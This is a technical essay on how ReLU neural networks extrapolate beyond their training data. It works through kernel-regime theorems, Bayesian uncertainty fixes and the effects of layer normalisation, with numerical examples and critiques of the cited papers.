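The gradient-descent and Bayesian columns also differ, most clearly at $(-1,0)$. Lee and colleagues show that, unless gradient descent trains only the last layer, the trained networks are generally not samples from the posterior of any probabilistic model. The spread among networks trained from different random starts is therefore not a Bayesian uncertainty, even at infinite width.

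The RBF kernel's values shrink rapidly with distance, so the weighted sum goes to zero, the prior mean of the process, far from the data. Along the first axis, its predictions are 0.667 at $(2,0)$, 0.154 at $(3,0)$ and 0.013 at $(4,0)$, where the wide ReLU network predicts 2, 3 and 4. A longer length scale would delay the return to zero but not prevent it. Both kernels fit the two points exactly, so the choice between them is an assumption about the region outside the data.

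### How far a Bayesian treatment repairs overconfidence

Far from the data, the posterior variance of the RBF process levels off at its prior value of 1. The prior variance of the wide ReLU network is $|x|^2$, which grows without limit. In the example, its posterior variance grows as $t^2$ along every ray except the two that pass through training points. This growth only partly fixes the overconfidence of ReLU classifiers far from the data.

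In a classifier with two classes, let $m$ and $v$ be the mean and variance of the gap between the two scores. Averaging the confidence over the uncertainty in the gap gives approximately $\sigma\big(m/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. On the last straight stretch of a ray, $m$ grows like $t$ and $v$ like $t^2$, so the ratio inside $\sigma$ approaches a constant, and so does the confidence. If the gap's mean and standard deviation are both $0.3t$, the confidence approaches 0.83, whereas it would approach 1 if the uncertainty were ignored.

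Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove an upper limit of this kind for two-class ReLU networks of finite width. They replace the trained weights with a normal distribution centred on them, and doing this for the last layer alone is enough. Their experiments use a Laplace approximation, which sets the spread of that distribution from the curvature of the loss, so weights that the data barely constrain get a wide spread. Under the formula above, replacing the weights in this way does not change which class the network predicts, so it does not affect accuracy.

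They tested it on images of random noise multiplied by 100. Ordinary two-class networks were at least 98.8% confident on average. With the Laplace approximation, average confidence was 50.6% for a pair of CIFAR-10 classes, close to the ideal of 50%, and 67.5% for a pair of MNIST digits. Confidence on ordinary MNIST test images also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4%. They had used unscaled noise images to tune the method, so noise was not entirely new to it.

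With more than two classes the theorem does not apply, and the results were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer method reduced confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10, but only from 100% to 99.9% for MNIST. Treating all layers as uncertain lowered the MNIST figure to 55.6% with the better of two approximations. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods performed well far from the data, which is hard to reconcile with the MNIST result. The title's claim that being "a bit" Bayesian fixes overconfidence is too strong.

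The same three researchers, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, acknowledged the problem later that year in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They traced it to the quadratic growth of the variance and added a Gaussian process whose variance grows like $t^3$. This process corresponds to infinitely many ReLU units with kinks at regular intervals out to infinity, so new units keep switching on as the input moves away. Infinite width alone would not have been enough because, as they note, the variance of Cho and Saul's ReLU kernel grows only quadratically.

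With cubic variance, the ratio inside $\sigma$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$, and confidence approaches an equal split between the classes, however many there are. The proof relies on a linearised network and on the approximate confidence formula above. Convergence can be slow. If we add a variance of $0.01t^3$ to the earlier example, confidence is 0.74 at $t=10$, 0.61 at $t=100$ and still 0.54 at $t=1{,}000$.

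The added process has almost no variance near the training data, so it can go on top of a trained network without retraining, and it doesn't change the mean prediction. For the same reason, the data do little to determine how fast the uncertainty grows, so the user has to set that rate. In experiments with scaled test images, the extended networks reached an equal split at fairly small scaling factors.

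A version that also adds uncertainty in the hidden layers helped detect unfamiliar images of normal size, but how much it helped depended on the training dataset. At a true-positive rate of 95%, a detector based on this version had a false-positive rate of 3.6% for networks trained on MNIST, compared with 24.8% for the plain Laplace method. The improvement was smaller for CIFAR-100, where the rate was 63.0%, compared with 69.5% for the plain method.

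### A test on the structure of the proton

Physicists have begun to use these kernels to estimate uncertainty. In *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, Elmer, Krippendorf and Ubiali (2026) reconstruct a parton distribution function, which describes how a proton's momentum is shared among its constituents. Their function gives the difference between up and down quarks in terms of $x$, the fraction of the proton's momentum that a quark carries. They generated 248 artificial measurements from a known curve, with realistic noise, so they could compare each method's stated uncertainty with its real error. The measurements cover $x$ from about 0.07 to 0.75.

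Their main score, measured within the range of the data, divides the real error by the stated uncertainty. A score near 1 is good, and a score well above 1 means overconfidence. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel scored 1.08. For the NTK, they used a network of ordinary width, treated its kernel as the covariance of a Gaussian process, and updated that process on the data. The score was 9.5 with the kernel from before training and 0.67 with the kernel from after 5,000 rounds of training, which means the stated uncertainty was then slightly too large.

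At infinite width these two kernels would be the same, so this network was clearly not in the kernel regime. The kernel after training worked much better, but computing it requires training the network first, so it can't be used to forecast the result of training. Elmer and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison uses only one network and one draw of the noise.

They also trained an ensemble of networks on a single noisy dataset, each from different random starting weights, and it scored 2.8. The spread of such an ensemble reflects the starting weights but not the measurement noise, and the leftover term in the NTK formula has the same limitation. When they instead gave each network its own copy of the data with fresh noise added, the score fell to 0.74.

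There are no measurements below $x=0.07$, and the result there depended mostly on an assumption. Elmer and colleagues multiplied most of their models by $x^{\alpha}(1-x)^{\beta}$ to build in the behaviour that theory suggests at the two ends of the range. Fits with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\alpha=1$ agreed where there were data and differed substantially below $x=0.07$. This factor also forces the variance of the Gaussian processes towards zero at both ends, so their uncertainty bands were narrowest where the data constrained the result least, and at small $x$ the bands missed the true curve.

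## Predicting a ReLU network along a ray, and knowing when it is right

If an infinitely wide ReLU network has biases, its prediction along a ray curves at first and only approaches a straight line. Xu and colleagues prove how quickly this happens and give conditions on the training data under which the line matches the true function.

### The theorem

Their Theorem 1 covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained on the squared loss in the kernel regime. For every direction $v$ there is a slope $\beta_v$ such that, for any step $h>0$ and all large $t$,

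$$\left|\frac{f((t+h)v)-f(tv)}{h}-\beta_v\right|\le\frac{C}{t}.$$

Both $\beta_v$ and $C$ depend on the training data and the direction. The theorem describes the mean prediction. A single network's prediction also includes a term left over from its random initialization, which also approaches a straight line but adds a random amount to the slope.

### The proof

The proof treats the bias as one more input that always equals 1, so the input becomes $\hat x=[x\,|\,1]$. Each possible weight vector $w$ then supplies two features, which are $\hat x$ itself and $w\cdot\hat x$ if the unit is on, and zero if it is off. The network's output is a weighted combination of all these features:

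$$f(x)=\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\big(b_w\cdot\hat x+c_w\,(w\cdot\hat x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot\hat x\ge 0)\Big].$$

Many choices of the coefficients $b_w$ and $c_w$ fit the training data. Kernel regression picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, because any part of the coefficients that has no effect at the training points only adds to that sum.

The expression in the large brackets is linear in $x$, so the function can bend only where the on/off indicator $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ changes. On the ray, a unit is on at $[tv\,|\,1]$ exactly when it is on at $[v\,|\,1/t]$, which approaches $[v\,|\,0]$ as $t$ grows. When $v$ has length 1, the angle between $[v\,|\,1/t]$ and $[v\,|\,0]$ is $\arctan(1/t)$ (Xu and colleagues write $\arctan(C/t)$). Random weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction, so the fraction of units that switch somewhere beyond $tv$ is $\arctan(1/t)/\pi$. This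 is 25% at $t=1$, 3.2% at $t=10$ and 0.3% at $t=100$.

The slope between $t$ and $t+h$ has two sources of error. Units that have yet to switch contribute the wrong slope, and their share is below $1/(\pi t)$. The share of units that switch between $t$ and $t+h$ is at most $h/(\pi t(t+h))$, and each can change the output by an amount proportional to the input's length, roughly $t+h$. After division by $h$, this second error is also of order $1/t$.

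Both estimates fail if the few units that are about to switch can have enormous coefficients. Finite data rule this out. Kernel regression builds the coefficients out of the training points, as Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, writes out:

$$b_w=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,\hat x_i\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot\hat x_i\ge0),\qquad c_w=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i\,(w\cdot\hat x_i)\,\mathbf{1}(w\cdot\hat x_i\ge0).$$

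So $|b_w|$ is at most $\sum_i|\alpha_i||\hat x_i|$ for every $w$. The other coefficient grows at most in proportion to $|w|$, which is harmless because normally distributed weights are rarely very large. A small norm alone would not have been enough, because functions of norm 1 in this feature space can be arbitrarily steep, as Bietti and Mairal (2019) prove in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*. The bound depends on the dataset, so $C$ may grow as data are added.

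### What the rate adds

The argument from finitely many linear regions puts no limit on where the last bend is. In the three-point network it was at $x=2$, but it could as easily have been at $x=2{,}000$. The argument does not apply at infinite width, because there are infinitely many units, but Theorem 1 does, and it gives a rate. As Rocha and colleagues explain, the region argument is about what the architecture can represent, while Theorem 1 is about what gradient descent converges to.

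Xu and colleagues also say that their result describes the function close to the training data. I don't think the theorem quite supports this, because it doesn't give the value of $C$. One has to compute how soon a particular prediction becomes straight.

For the three points from the first section (inputs −1, 0 and 1, outputs 1, 0 and 1), the calculation is short. With the bias as an extra input of 1, solving the kernel equations gives coefficients of 0.752, −1.367 and 0.752. For $t\ge1$ the prediction then simplifies to

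$$f(t)=0.795\,t+0.137+0.087\arctan(1/t).$$

| Input $t$ | Units still to switch | Slope at $t$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.752 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.786 | 2.55 |
| 10 | 3.2% | 0.794 | 8.10 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.795 | 79.65 |

The slope is already close to its final value where the data end. Its error is $0.087/(1+t^2)$, which falls like $1/t^2$, faster than the $1/t$ rate the theorem guarantees. The same is true of any fixed, finite dataset, because $f(tv)/t$ is a smooth function of $1/t$ near zero and the two errors in the proof cancel to first order.

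The data lie exactly on $|x|$, so most people would guess that the prediction continues along that line. The three-unit network trained with weight decay came close, with an output near 3 at $x=3$. The kernel regime gives 2.55 there, and its prediction drops further below $|x|$ as $x$ grows. Theorem 1 guarantees that the prediction becomes a line, but not that the line has the right slope.

### When the line is correct

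If the target is not linear along rays, a ReLU network will eventually get it wrong. The network can also get linear targets wrong. Suppose a wide network without biases learns $f(x)=x$ from positive numbers only. In one dimension, its kernel is $2xx'$ if the two inputs have the same sign and zero otherwise. Its mean prediction is therefore $x$ for every positive input and 0 for every negative one, so it has learned $\max(0,x)$. Adding more positive examples would not change this prediction.

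Xu and colleagues prove (Lemma 1) that a two-layer ReLU network trained in the kernel regime learns a linear target $\beta\cdot x$ in $d$ dimensions exactly, at every input, if the training inputs include $d$ mutually perpendicular vectors and the negative of each. As few as $2d$ examples are therefore enough.

Their proof takes several pages, but there is a shortcut through the kernel formula. Since $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$, the kernel of a network without biases satisfies

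$$\Theta(x,x')-\Theta(x,-x')=2\,x\cdot x'.$$

A pair of opposite training points can therefore produce a linear function. With $d$ independent pairs, kernel regression can build any linear function from its training points, and if that function fits the labels, it is the smallest-norm fit. Different pairs don't need to be perpendicular to each other, and the two vectors in a pair may have different lengths.

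The example with two training points shows the change. It had $(1,0)$ with label 1 and $(0,1)$ with label 0, and the mean prediction at $(-1,0)$ was −0.026. Now add $(-1,0)$ with label −1 and $(0,-1)$ with label 0. The kernel values are still 2 and 0.318, with 0 between opposite points. Coefficients of $\tfrac12$ on $(1,0)$, $-\tfrac12$ on $(-1,0)$ and zero on the other two points fit all four labels. At $(1,0)$ the output is $2\times\tfrac12=1$, and at $(0,1)$ it is $0.318\times\tfrac12-0.318\times\tfrac12=0$. The prediction at any input is then

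$$f(x)=\tfrac12\big[\Theta(x,(1,0))-\Theta(x,(-1,0))\big]=x_1,$$

the first coordinate, at every point of the plane. Ordinary linear regression without an intercept would have found this from the first two points. The network needs the other two because it could also have fitted a function that bends at the origin.

Part of this result doesn't depend on the kernel regime. In any two-layer ReLU network without biases, whatever its width or training method, $f(x)-f(-x)$ is linear in $x$, again because $\max(0,z)-\max(0,-z)=z$. Any such network that fits the four labels therefore has $f(x)-f(-x)=2x_1$. Bietti and Mairal likewise found that the only odd functions the kernel can represent are linear. The labels don't determine the even part, $f(x)+f(-x)$, which the smallest-norm fit sets to zero. A single network trained from random starting weights keeps some of this even part. Its output at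 $(1,1)$ averages 1, with a standard deviation of 0.47 over the starting weights, while its output on the two axes is exact.

Theorem 2 replaces the hand-picked points with a condition on the training distribution. Its support must contain a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube or a sphere around the origin. The prediction then converges to the linear target as the number of examples grows, because a large enough sample comes arbitrarily close to containing the opposite pairs that Lemma 1 needs. The proof gives no useful sample size, because it relies on a batch of $2d$ random points landing near a set of such pairs, which would take impractically many examples with 32 inputs. The experiments below needed far fewer.

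Many real datasets fail the condition because features such as prices, ages and pixel values are never negative. Subtracting the average from each feature centers the data on the origin, but the data may still not cover every direction.

### Biases weaken the guarantee

The proofs of Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 omit the bias that the proof of Theorem 1 includes. Adding the bias to the four-point example as an extra input of 1 changes the prediction at $(10,0)$ from 10 to 6.43 and makes the final slope in that direction 0.595. The extra input equals 1 at every training point, so the data can never contain the negative of $[x\,|\,1]$.

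More data from the same range hardly helps. With a single input, examples of $f(x)=x$ filling the interval from −1 to 1 raise the final slope only to about 0.60. A wider range helps much more, because the bias then matters less relative to the inputs. Two training points at −5 and 5 give a final slope of 0.91, and two at −10 and 10 give 0.96. These figures assume that biases start with the same spread as the other weights. Smaller starting biases would bring the slope closer to 1.

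So we can predict exact linear extrapolation only if the network has no biases, or if the inputs are large compared with the biases. The shortcut proof relies on the kernel's restriction on odd functions, and Bietti and Mairal mention in passing that a bias may remove this restriction.

### Experiments with ordinary networks

Xu and colleagues tested the theory on networks with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, trained with plain stochastic gradient descent or Adam at a range of learning rates. None of these networks is infinitely wide, and half are deeper than those the theorems cover.

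To check for straightness, they chose 5,000 random directions for each of more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. Along each direction they recorded about 100 predictions, from the edge of the training data to ten times the data's radius further out. They then fitted a straight line to the predictions and computed $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains. The appendix reports that $R^2$ was above 0.99 for more than 96% of the results, which is a better figure to use than the main text's claim that it was always above 0.99.

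An $R^2$ of 0.99 is also a weaker test of linearity than it sounds. Over the same stretch, from 1 to 11 when the radius is 1, a straight line fitted to $x^2$ has an $R^2$ of 0.956, and one fitted to $\sqrt{x}$ has 0.982. Both fall below 0.99, but a gentler curve could pass. I read the result as good evidence that most networks are nearly linear soon after the data end.

To test accuracy, they trained networks on 20,000 points with coordinates between −0.5 and 0.5 or between −1 and 1, or on spheres of radius 0.5 or 1, and tested them as far out as 10. The square-root target used only non-negative inputs. The networks generally failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, whatever the settings. The outcome did depend on the settings for the sum of absolute values, $|x_1|+\dots+|x_d|$, which is linear along every ray. One network continued $|x|$ correctly, but another with different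 settings did not. This fits the three-point calculation, in which the prediction became a line with the wrong slope.

The networks did much better on linear targets. With 10,000 training points that covered all directions, up to 5 or 10 from the origin, they extrapolated well to test ranges of 20 and 50 under most settings. Xu and colleagues base their analysis of graph networks, in the same paper, on this result. They then removed directions from the training data by fixing the first input at 0.1 or by keeping some inputs always positive or always negative. In 32 dimensions they restricted 1, 16 or all 32 inputs. The errors became much larger, and the networks often failed to extrapolate, although the targets were still linear.

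Some of the test sets were easier than pure extrapolation because the test cubes contain the training cubes. With one input, training on −10 to 10 and testing on −20 to 20 puts half the test points inside the training range. With 32 inputs, the overlap is negligible.

They also checked Lemma 1 directly by computing kernel regression on 100 randomly rotated sets of $2d$ points, and the error was zero up to rounding. They warn that reproducing this requires one particular implementation of the kernel, because others use different settings. They don't say which settings matter, but the treatment of biases could well be one.

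### Curved predictions near the origin

In Theorem 1, "far" means far from the origin, which need not be where the data are. Kim studies the reverse case, where the test input is near the origin and all the training data lie very far from it in one direction. The test input is then just as far from the data, but Kim finds that the prediction there is quadratic.

One training point is enough to see this. Give a wide network with biases the input −1,000 with the label 1,000. Near the origin its mean prediction is very nearly

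$$f(x)=0.159-0.5\,x+0.318\,x\arctan x.$$

For small $x$, $\arctan x$ is close to $x$, so the last term is close to $0.318x^2$ and the prediction is close to a parabola. The two are still close at $x=0.5$, where the formula gives −0.017 and the parabola −0.011, but at $x=3$ the formula gives −0.148 and the parabola 1.52. Further to the right the prediction levels off at −0.159, and far to the left it approaches the line $-x-0.159$. The function is therefore curved near the origin and straight far from it, as Theorem 1 requires, so the two results don't conflict.

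Kim's theorem also states that every derivative beyond the second vanishes at the origin. This is incorrect because $x\arctan x$ has a non-zero fourth derivative there. The proof ignores the derivatives of the normal density from which the weights are drawn. The quadratic description therefore holds only as a local approximation.

The network bends where its units switch. On a line through the origin, a unit with input weight $w$ and bias $b$ switches at $-b/w$, and for random weights half of these points lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, wherever the data are. For example, if a wide network receives the years 1990 to 2020 as raw numbers, nearly all its units switch long before 1990, so it is almost straight throughout the data and beyond. If we first subtract 2005 from every year, many of the switching points fall among the data, and the network can bend there.

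## Recognising networks whose outputs level off

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the activations in every layer, which is why the output keeps growing along a ray. Layer normalisation breaks this link. It takes the activations $z_1,\dots,z_m$ of one layer, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde z_j=\frac{z_j-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

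For any input, the $m$ normalised activations have mean 0 and variance 1, so they form a vector of length $\sqrt m$. If every path from input to output goes through this normalisation step, the later layers receive only points on a sphere of fixed size. A continuous function on a sphere is bounded, so the output is bounded for any finite weights. Far enough along a ray, the activations of a ReLU network before normalisation have the form $tp+q$, where $t$ is the position along the ray and $p$ and $q$ are fixed. Their standard deviation $\sigma$ normally grows in proportion to $t$. Dividing by $\sigma$ removes this growth, so the output approaches a constant that depends on the ray's direction.

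This argument gives no upper bound on the constant. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) gives one for infinitely wide networks.

### What one normalisation layer does to the kernel

They first prove that, for fully connected networks of ReLU-like units with no normalisation, some finite dataset makes the mean prediction unbounded. One training point $x_1$ with a nonzero label $y$ is enough, because the mean prediction at $tx_1$ is $y\,\Theta(tx_1,x_1)/\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ and the kernel grows with $t$. Their own proof covers larger datasets in which every two inputs have a positive inner product. Raw images nearly always satisfy this, since pixel values are never negative.

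If a network has a layer normalisation anywhere, the kernel value $\Theta(x,x)$ provably stays below some constant $C$ for every input. The weights after the normalisation receive only normalised activations, so their contribution to the kernel can't grow with the input. For the weights before it, the derivative of the output contains the size of the incoming signal, which grows with the input, and the factor $1/\sigma$ from the normalisation, which shrinks at the same rate, so their product stays bounded.

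The kernel is easy to write down for a two-layer ReLU network with normalisation between the first layer's weighted sums and its ReLUs. Treat the bias as an extra input of 1 again, and let $u$ be the cosine of the angle between $[x\,|\,1]$ and $[x'\,|\,1]$. The kernel is then the earlier one without its length factors:

$$\Theta(x,x')=k_1(u)+u\,k_0(u).$$

It equals 2 when the inputs coincide, so $C=2$. Ziomek and colleagues call $u$ the soft cosine similarity, and they prove that the kernel depends on nothing else whenever the network begins with a linear layer followed by a normalisation. (Their proof goes wrong where it differentiates the normalisation, because it replaces a matrix of rank one with the identity matrix. The conclusion survives the correction.)

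On the three-point dataset (inputs −1, 0 and 1, outputs 1, 0 and 1), kernel regression gives these mean predictions:

| Input $t$ | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.55 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 8.10 | 1.14 |
| 100 | 79.65 | 1.13 |

The normalised network levels off almost as soon as the data end, and its prediction approaches 1.12.

### A limit on the plateau

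The limit on the mean prediction takes three inequalities. The prediction is $\Theta(x,X)\Theta^{-1}y$, so its size is at most the product of the sizes of its three parts. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no kernel value $\Theta(x,x_i)$ exceeds $C$, so the row of $n$ values has length at most $\sqrt n\,C$. The inverse matrix stretches a vector by at most $1/\lambda_{\min}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the training inputs. The label vector has length at most $\sqrt n\max|y|$. Multiplying these gives

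$$|\mathbb{E}f(x)|\le\frac{n\,C\max|y|}{\lambda_{\min}}.$$

The paper prints a different formula, $n\sqrt{C\max|y|/\lambda_{\min}}$, which can't be right. Multiplying all labels by 100 multiplies every prediction by 100 but the printed limit by only 10. For example, with one training point labelled 1,000 and the kernel above, $C=\lambda_{\min}=2$, so the printed limit is 31.6, but the network outputs 1,000 at the training point.

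Kernel regression is linear in its features, so applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the features instead of the kernel values gives a correct limit with a square root, $\max|y|\sqrt{nC/\lambda_{\min}}$, which is never larger than the limit above. For the three points, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.334, so the limit above is 18 and this one is 4.2, while the prediction never exceeds 1.15. Both limits get much looser on large datasets, where many inputs are nearly alike and $\lambda_{\min}$ is close to zero. They prove that the prediction is bounded, but they will rarely be tight enough to use as a safety margin.

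### Why the training method still matters

Their Proposition 3.4 shows that no single limit covers all the networks that fit the data, even if every one of them has a normalisation layer. The proof builds a network that almost bypasses its own normalisation. In the simplest version, a layer has the four activations $1000$, $x$, $-x$ and $-1000$. Their mean is zero, and for moderate $x$ their standard deviation hardly depends on $x$, because the two constants dominate it. The next layer can therefore multiply by a fixed number to recover $x$. The network as a whole computes

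$$g(x)=\frac{1000\,x}{\sqrt{1000^2+x^2}},$$

which is 99.5 at $x=100$, 707 at $x=1{,}000$ and never more than 1,000. Replacing 1,000 with a larger constant moves the plateau as far out as we like without noticeably changing the fit.

Ziomek and colleagues conclude that such guarantees require an analysis of training. A limit calculated from the data does require one, but each of these networks is still bounded, as the sphere argument showed. The proposition matters to forecasters because a normalised network can continue in a nearly straight line well past its data before it levels off. Gradient descent from ordinary starting weights is unlikely to produce such extreme constants, but large biases in a trained network are a warning sign.

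### Experiments with normalisation

Ziomek and colleagues tested ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. They first fitted 100 points from a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, using five random starts for each. Networks without normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it levelled off quickly, wherever the normalisation was placed. Levelling off is wrong for the straight line, and the authors note that a bounded prediction need not be correct.

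A more realistic test used 45,730 proteins. The task was to predict a measure of structural deviation from nine physical and chemical measurements of each protein. The training set contained proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the test set contained the roughly 1,100 larger ones. The scores below are $R^2$ values, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Familiar sizes | Larger proteins |
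|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Normalisation before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The normalised networks did much better and also made fewer extreme predictions. But XGBoost, which adds up decision trees, did worst on the larger proteins, even though its predictions are bounded too, since a decision tree's output is constant beyond its last threshold. Bounded predictions therefore can't be the whole reason the normalised networks did better.

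In the last experiment, the networks estimated people's ages from photographs, using features from a fixed, previously trained image network. The training images had four of the dataset's five ethnicity labels, and the unfamiliar test images had the fifth, "Others". Over 250 runs, the networks with normalisation before the first hidden layer had an average $R^2$ of 0.47 on the unfamiliar group and 0.68 on the familiar ones. With normalisation before every layer, the figures were 0.42 and 0.66. Normalising only before the second layer worked less well on the unfamiliar group, and not normalising at all was worst. These results are weak evidence for the theorem, because faces from another group are not larger inputs, and there is little reason to expect the unnormalised networks to have been far out on a ray.

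### Drift towards the average answer

Image classifiers without layer normalisation can also give increasingly uniform outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that minimises the average training loss when the network ignores the input:

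$$f^*=\arg\min_f\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(f,y_i).$$

The constant that the network's outputs drift towards depends only on the labels and the loss. For squared error, it is the average label. For a classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the set of class frequencies, so a network trained on ten equally common classes would drift towards 10% confidence in each.

Experiments on eight datasets tested this with shifts such as added noise or blur, sketches in place of photographs, skin images from another country, and product reviews by other customers. Each shift was measured by how easily a simple trained classifier could tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The larger the shift, the closer the network's outputs were to the optimal constant solution. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and a transformer. Networks that predict a mean and a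 variance predicted a larger variance on shifted inputs, so the effect isn't just that all outputs shrink towards zero.

The evidence is uneven, though. For the product reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted examples that the network had misclassified. Misclassified examples tend to get less confident predictions even without a shift, so this choice favours the hypothesis. The text model was DistilBERT, a compressed version of an early language model, and the result may not hold for today's much larger models. Kang and colleagues also write that they can't yet say when the drift will occur or how strong it will be.

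### Shrinking features

Their explanation is that training tunes each layer's weights to a small set of directions in which the activations for training inputs vary. Activations for unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so each weight matrix passes on less of the signal. After several layers, little of it remains, and the biases determine most of the output.

Kang and colleagues checked this on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the signal in the later layers got weaker and overlapped less with the main directions of the weights. When they set the activations of a late layer to zero, the output was close to the optimal constant solution. They found the same trends in a larger network trained on ImageNet and in smaller networks with layer normalisation, batch normalisation or neither.

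They also prove a simplified version for deep ReLU networks without biases that classify inputs of length at most 1 into two classes. Gradient descent with tiny steps leads sufficiently deep and wide networks towards weight matrices that each respond mainly to one direction. If, in at least one layer, the activations for unfamiliar inputs have an average component of at most $\epsilon$ along that layer's direction, the average size of the output is at most a constant times the sum of $\epsilon$ and a term that depends on depth. The theorem doesn't prove that this component is small for unfamiliar inputs, which is a hypothesis that the measurements support.

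A second result is that the last layer's bias, if it has one, is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training points nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the optimal constant solution only if those points have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole dataset. Suppose 90% of the labels are +1, but the nearest points are half +1 and half −1. The bias is then zero, while the optimal constant for the exponential loss used in the theorem is $\tfrac12\ln 9\approx1.10$.

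Two exceptions fit the mechanism. Kang and colleagues found that adversarial digits, altered to mislead the classifier, produced larger activations than normal digits and moved the outputs away from the optimal constant solution. In a network that estimated age from faces, blurring the photographs produced the usual drift, but adding impulse noise, which speckles the image, increased the activations and raised the estimated age. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, an unfamiliar input that strongly activates a learned feature can produce a more extreme output than any ordinary input.

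They also use this drift to decide when a system should abstain. In their setup, a system earns 1 for a correct label, loses 4 for a wrong one, and gets 0 if it abstains. With ten equally common classes, a network that predicts these rewards has an optimal constant solution of $0.1\times1-0.9\times4=-3.5$ for every class and 0 for abstaining, so abstaining has the higher predicted reward. As the inputs became less familiar, this network abstained more and more often, while an ordinary classifier never did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier, because it had no rule for abstaining. It could have used the same drift by abstaining whenever its confidence fell below 80%, the break-even point for these rewards.

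### When each pattern applies

The two patterns look contradictory because "far" describes two different changes to the input. In the theorems about rays, the input vector gets longer but keeps its direction. In the experiments on drift, the images were blurred, rotated or redrawn, but their vectors stayed at roughly their normal length. Even the outputs of the networks in the simplified theorem on drift grow linearly along rays, since those networks have no biases. The theorem avoids this growth by limiting the input's length to 1.

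Kernel regression can produce both patterns in one network. Ziomek and colleagues suggest that in high dimensions the kernel is nearly constant over a large region of unfamiliar inputs of moderate size. To see the effect, take the two-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation, and train it on 100 inputs of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The kernel is 2 between an input and itself and 0.318 between different inputs. Now choose a new input at right angles to all of them. Its kernel value with every training input is 0.318 times its length, so every label gets equal weight, and the mean prediction is

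$$|x|\cdot\frac{0.318\times100}{1.682+0.318\times100}\cdot\bar y\approx0.95\,|x|\,\bar y,$$

where $\bar y$ is the average label. If the average label is 5, the prediction is 4.75 at length 1, close to the optimal constant solution, and 47.5 at length 10. Adding layer normalisation keeps it at 4.75 for every length. No features shrink in this example, since the kernel regime keeps them fixed, so drift towards the average can have more than one cause.

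A normalised network's output does not always level off at the optimal constant solution. For the three-point dataset, the average label is 0.67, but the normalised network's prediction approaches 1.12.

| Change to the input | ReLU network without layer normalisation | ReLU network with layer normalisation on every path |
|---|---|---|
| Larger, same direction | Straight line, usually sloping | Approaches a constant set by the direction |
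| Normal size, weak match to learned features | Often drifts towards the optimal constant solution | Often drifts towards the optimal constant solution |
| Normal size, strong match to a learned feature | Can move away from it | Can move away from it, within a limit |

### Telling them apart in practice

The check starts with the network actually in use, which may differ from the one in the training code. Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, describe layer normalisation as essential to virtually all large transformer language models, then remove it from trained models as large as GPT-2 XL. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a method that gradually replaces the internal normalisation layers with a fixed rescaling during training. A fixed rescaling does not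 limit growth, but by default the method keeps the final normalisation, just before the output, which is enough on its own to bound the output.

The position of the normalisation matters because many networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. A normalisation inside a skipped block bounds only what that block contributes, and the rest of the signal can keep growing. RMSNorm, a common variant that rescales the activations without subtracting their mean, bounds the output in the same way as layer normalisation. Batch normalisation usually doesn't, because after training it applies the same mean and variance to every input. (For language models the question rarely comes up in this form, since their inputs are tokens from a fixed list and nobody can make a token ten times larger.)

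The next step is to compare the unfamiliar inputs with the training inputs by their length, after any preprocessing, and by the size of the activations they produce in the last hidden layers. If the inputs are much longer than usual and the network has no normalisation or saturating unit to limit their effect, the output is more likely to follow a straight line than to level off. If the inputs have normal length but the late activations are weak, the output will probably be near the optimal constant solution, which can be computed from the training labels. Unusually strong late activations are a reason not to expect the output to move towards that constant. A handful of examples of the new kind of input is enough for a first check, but the impulse noise case shows that two kinds of corruption can have opposite effects on the same network.

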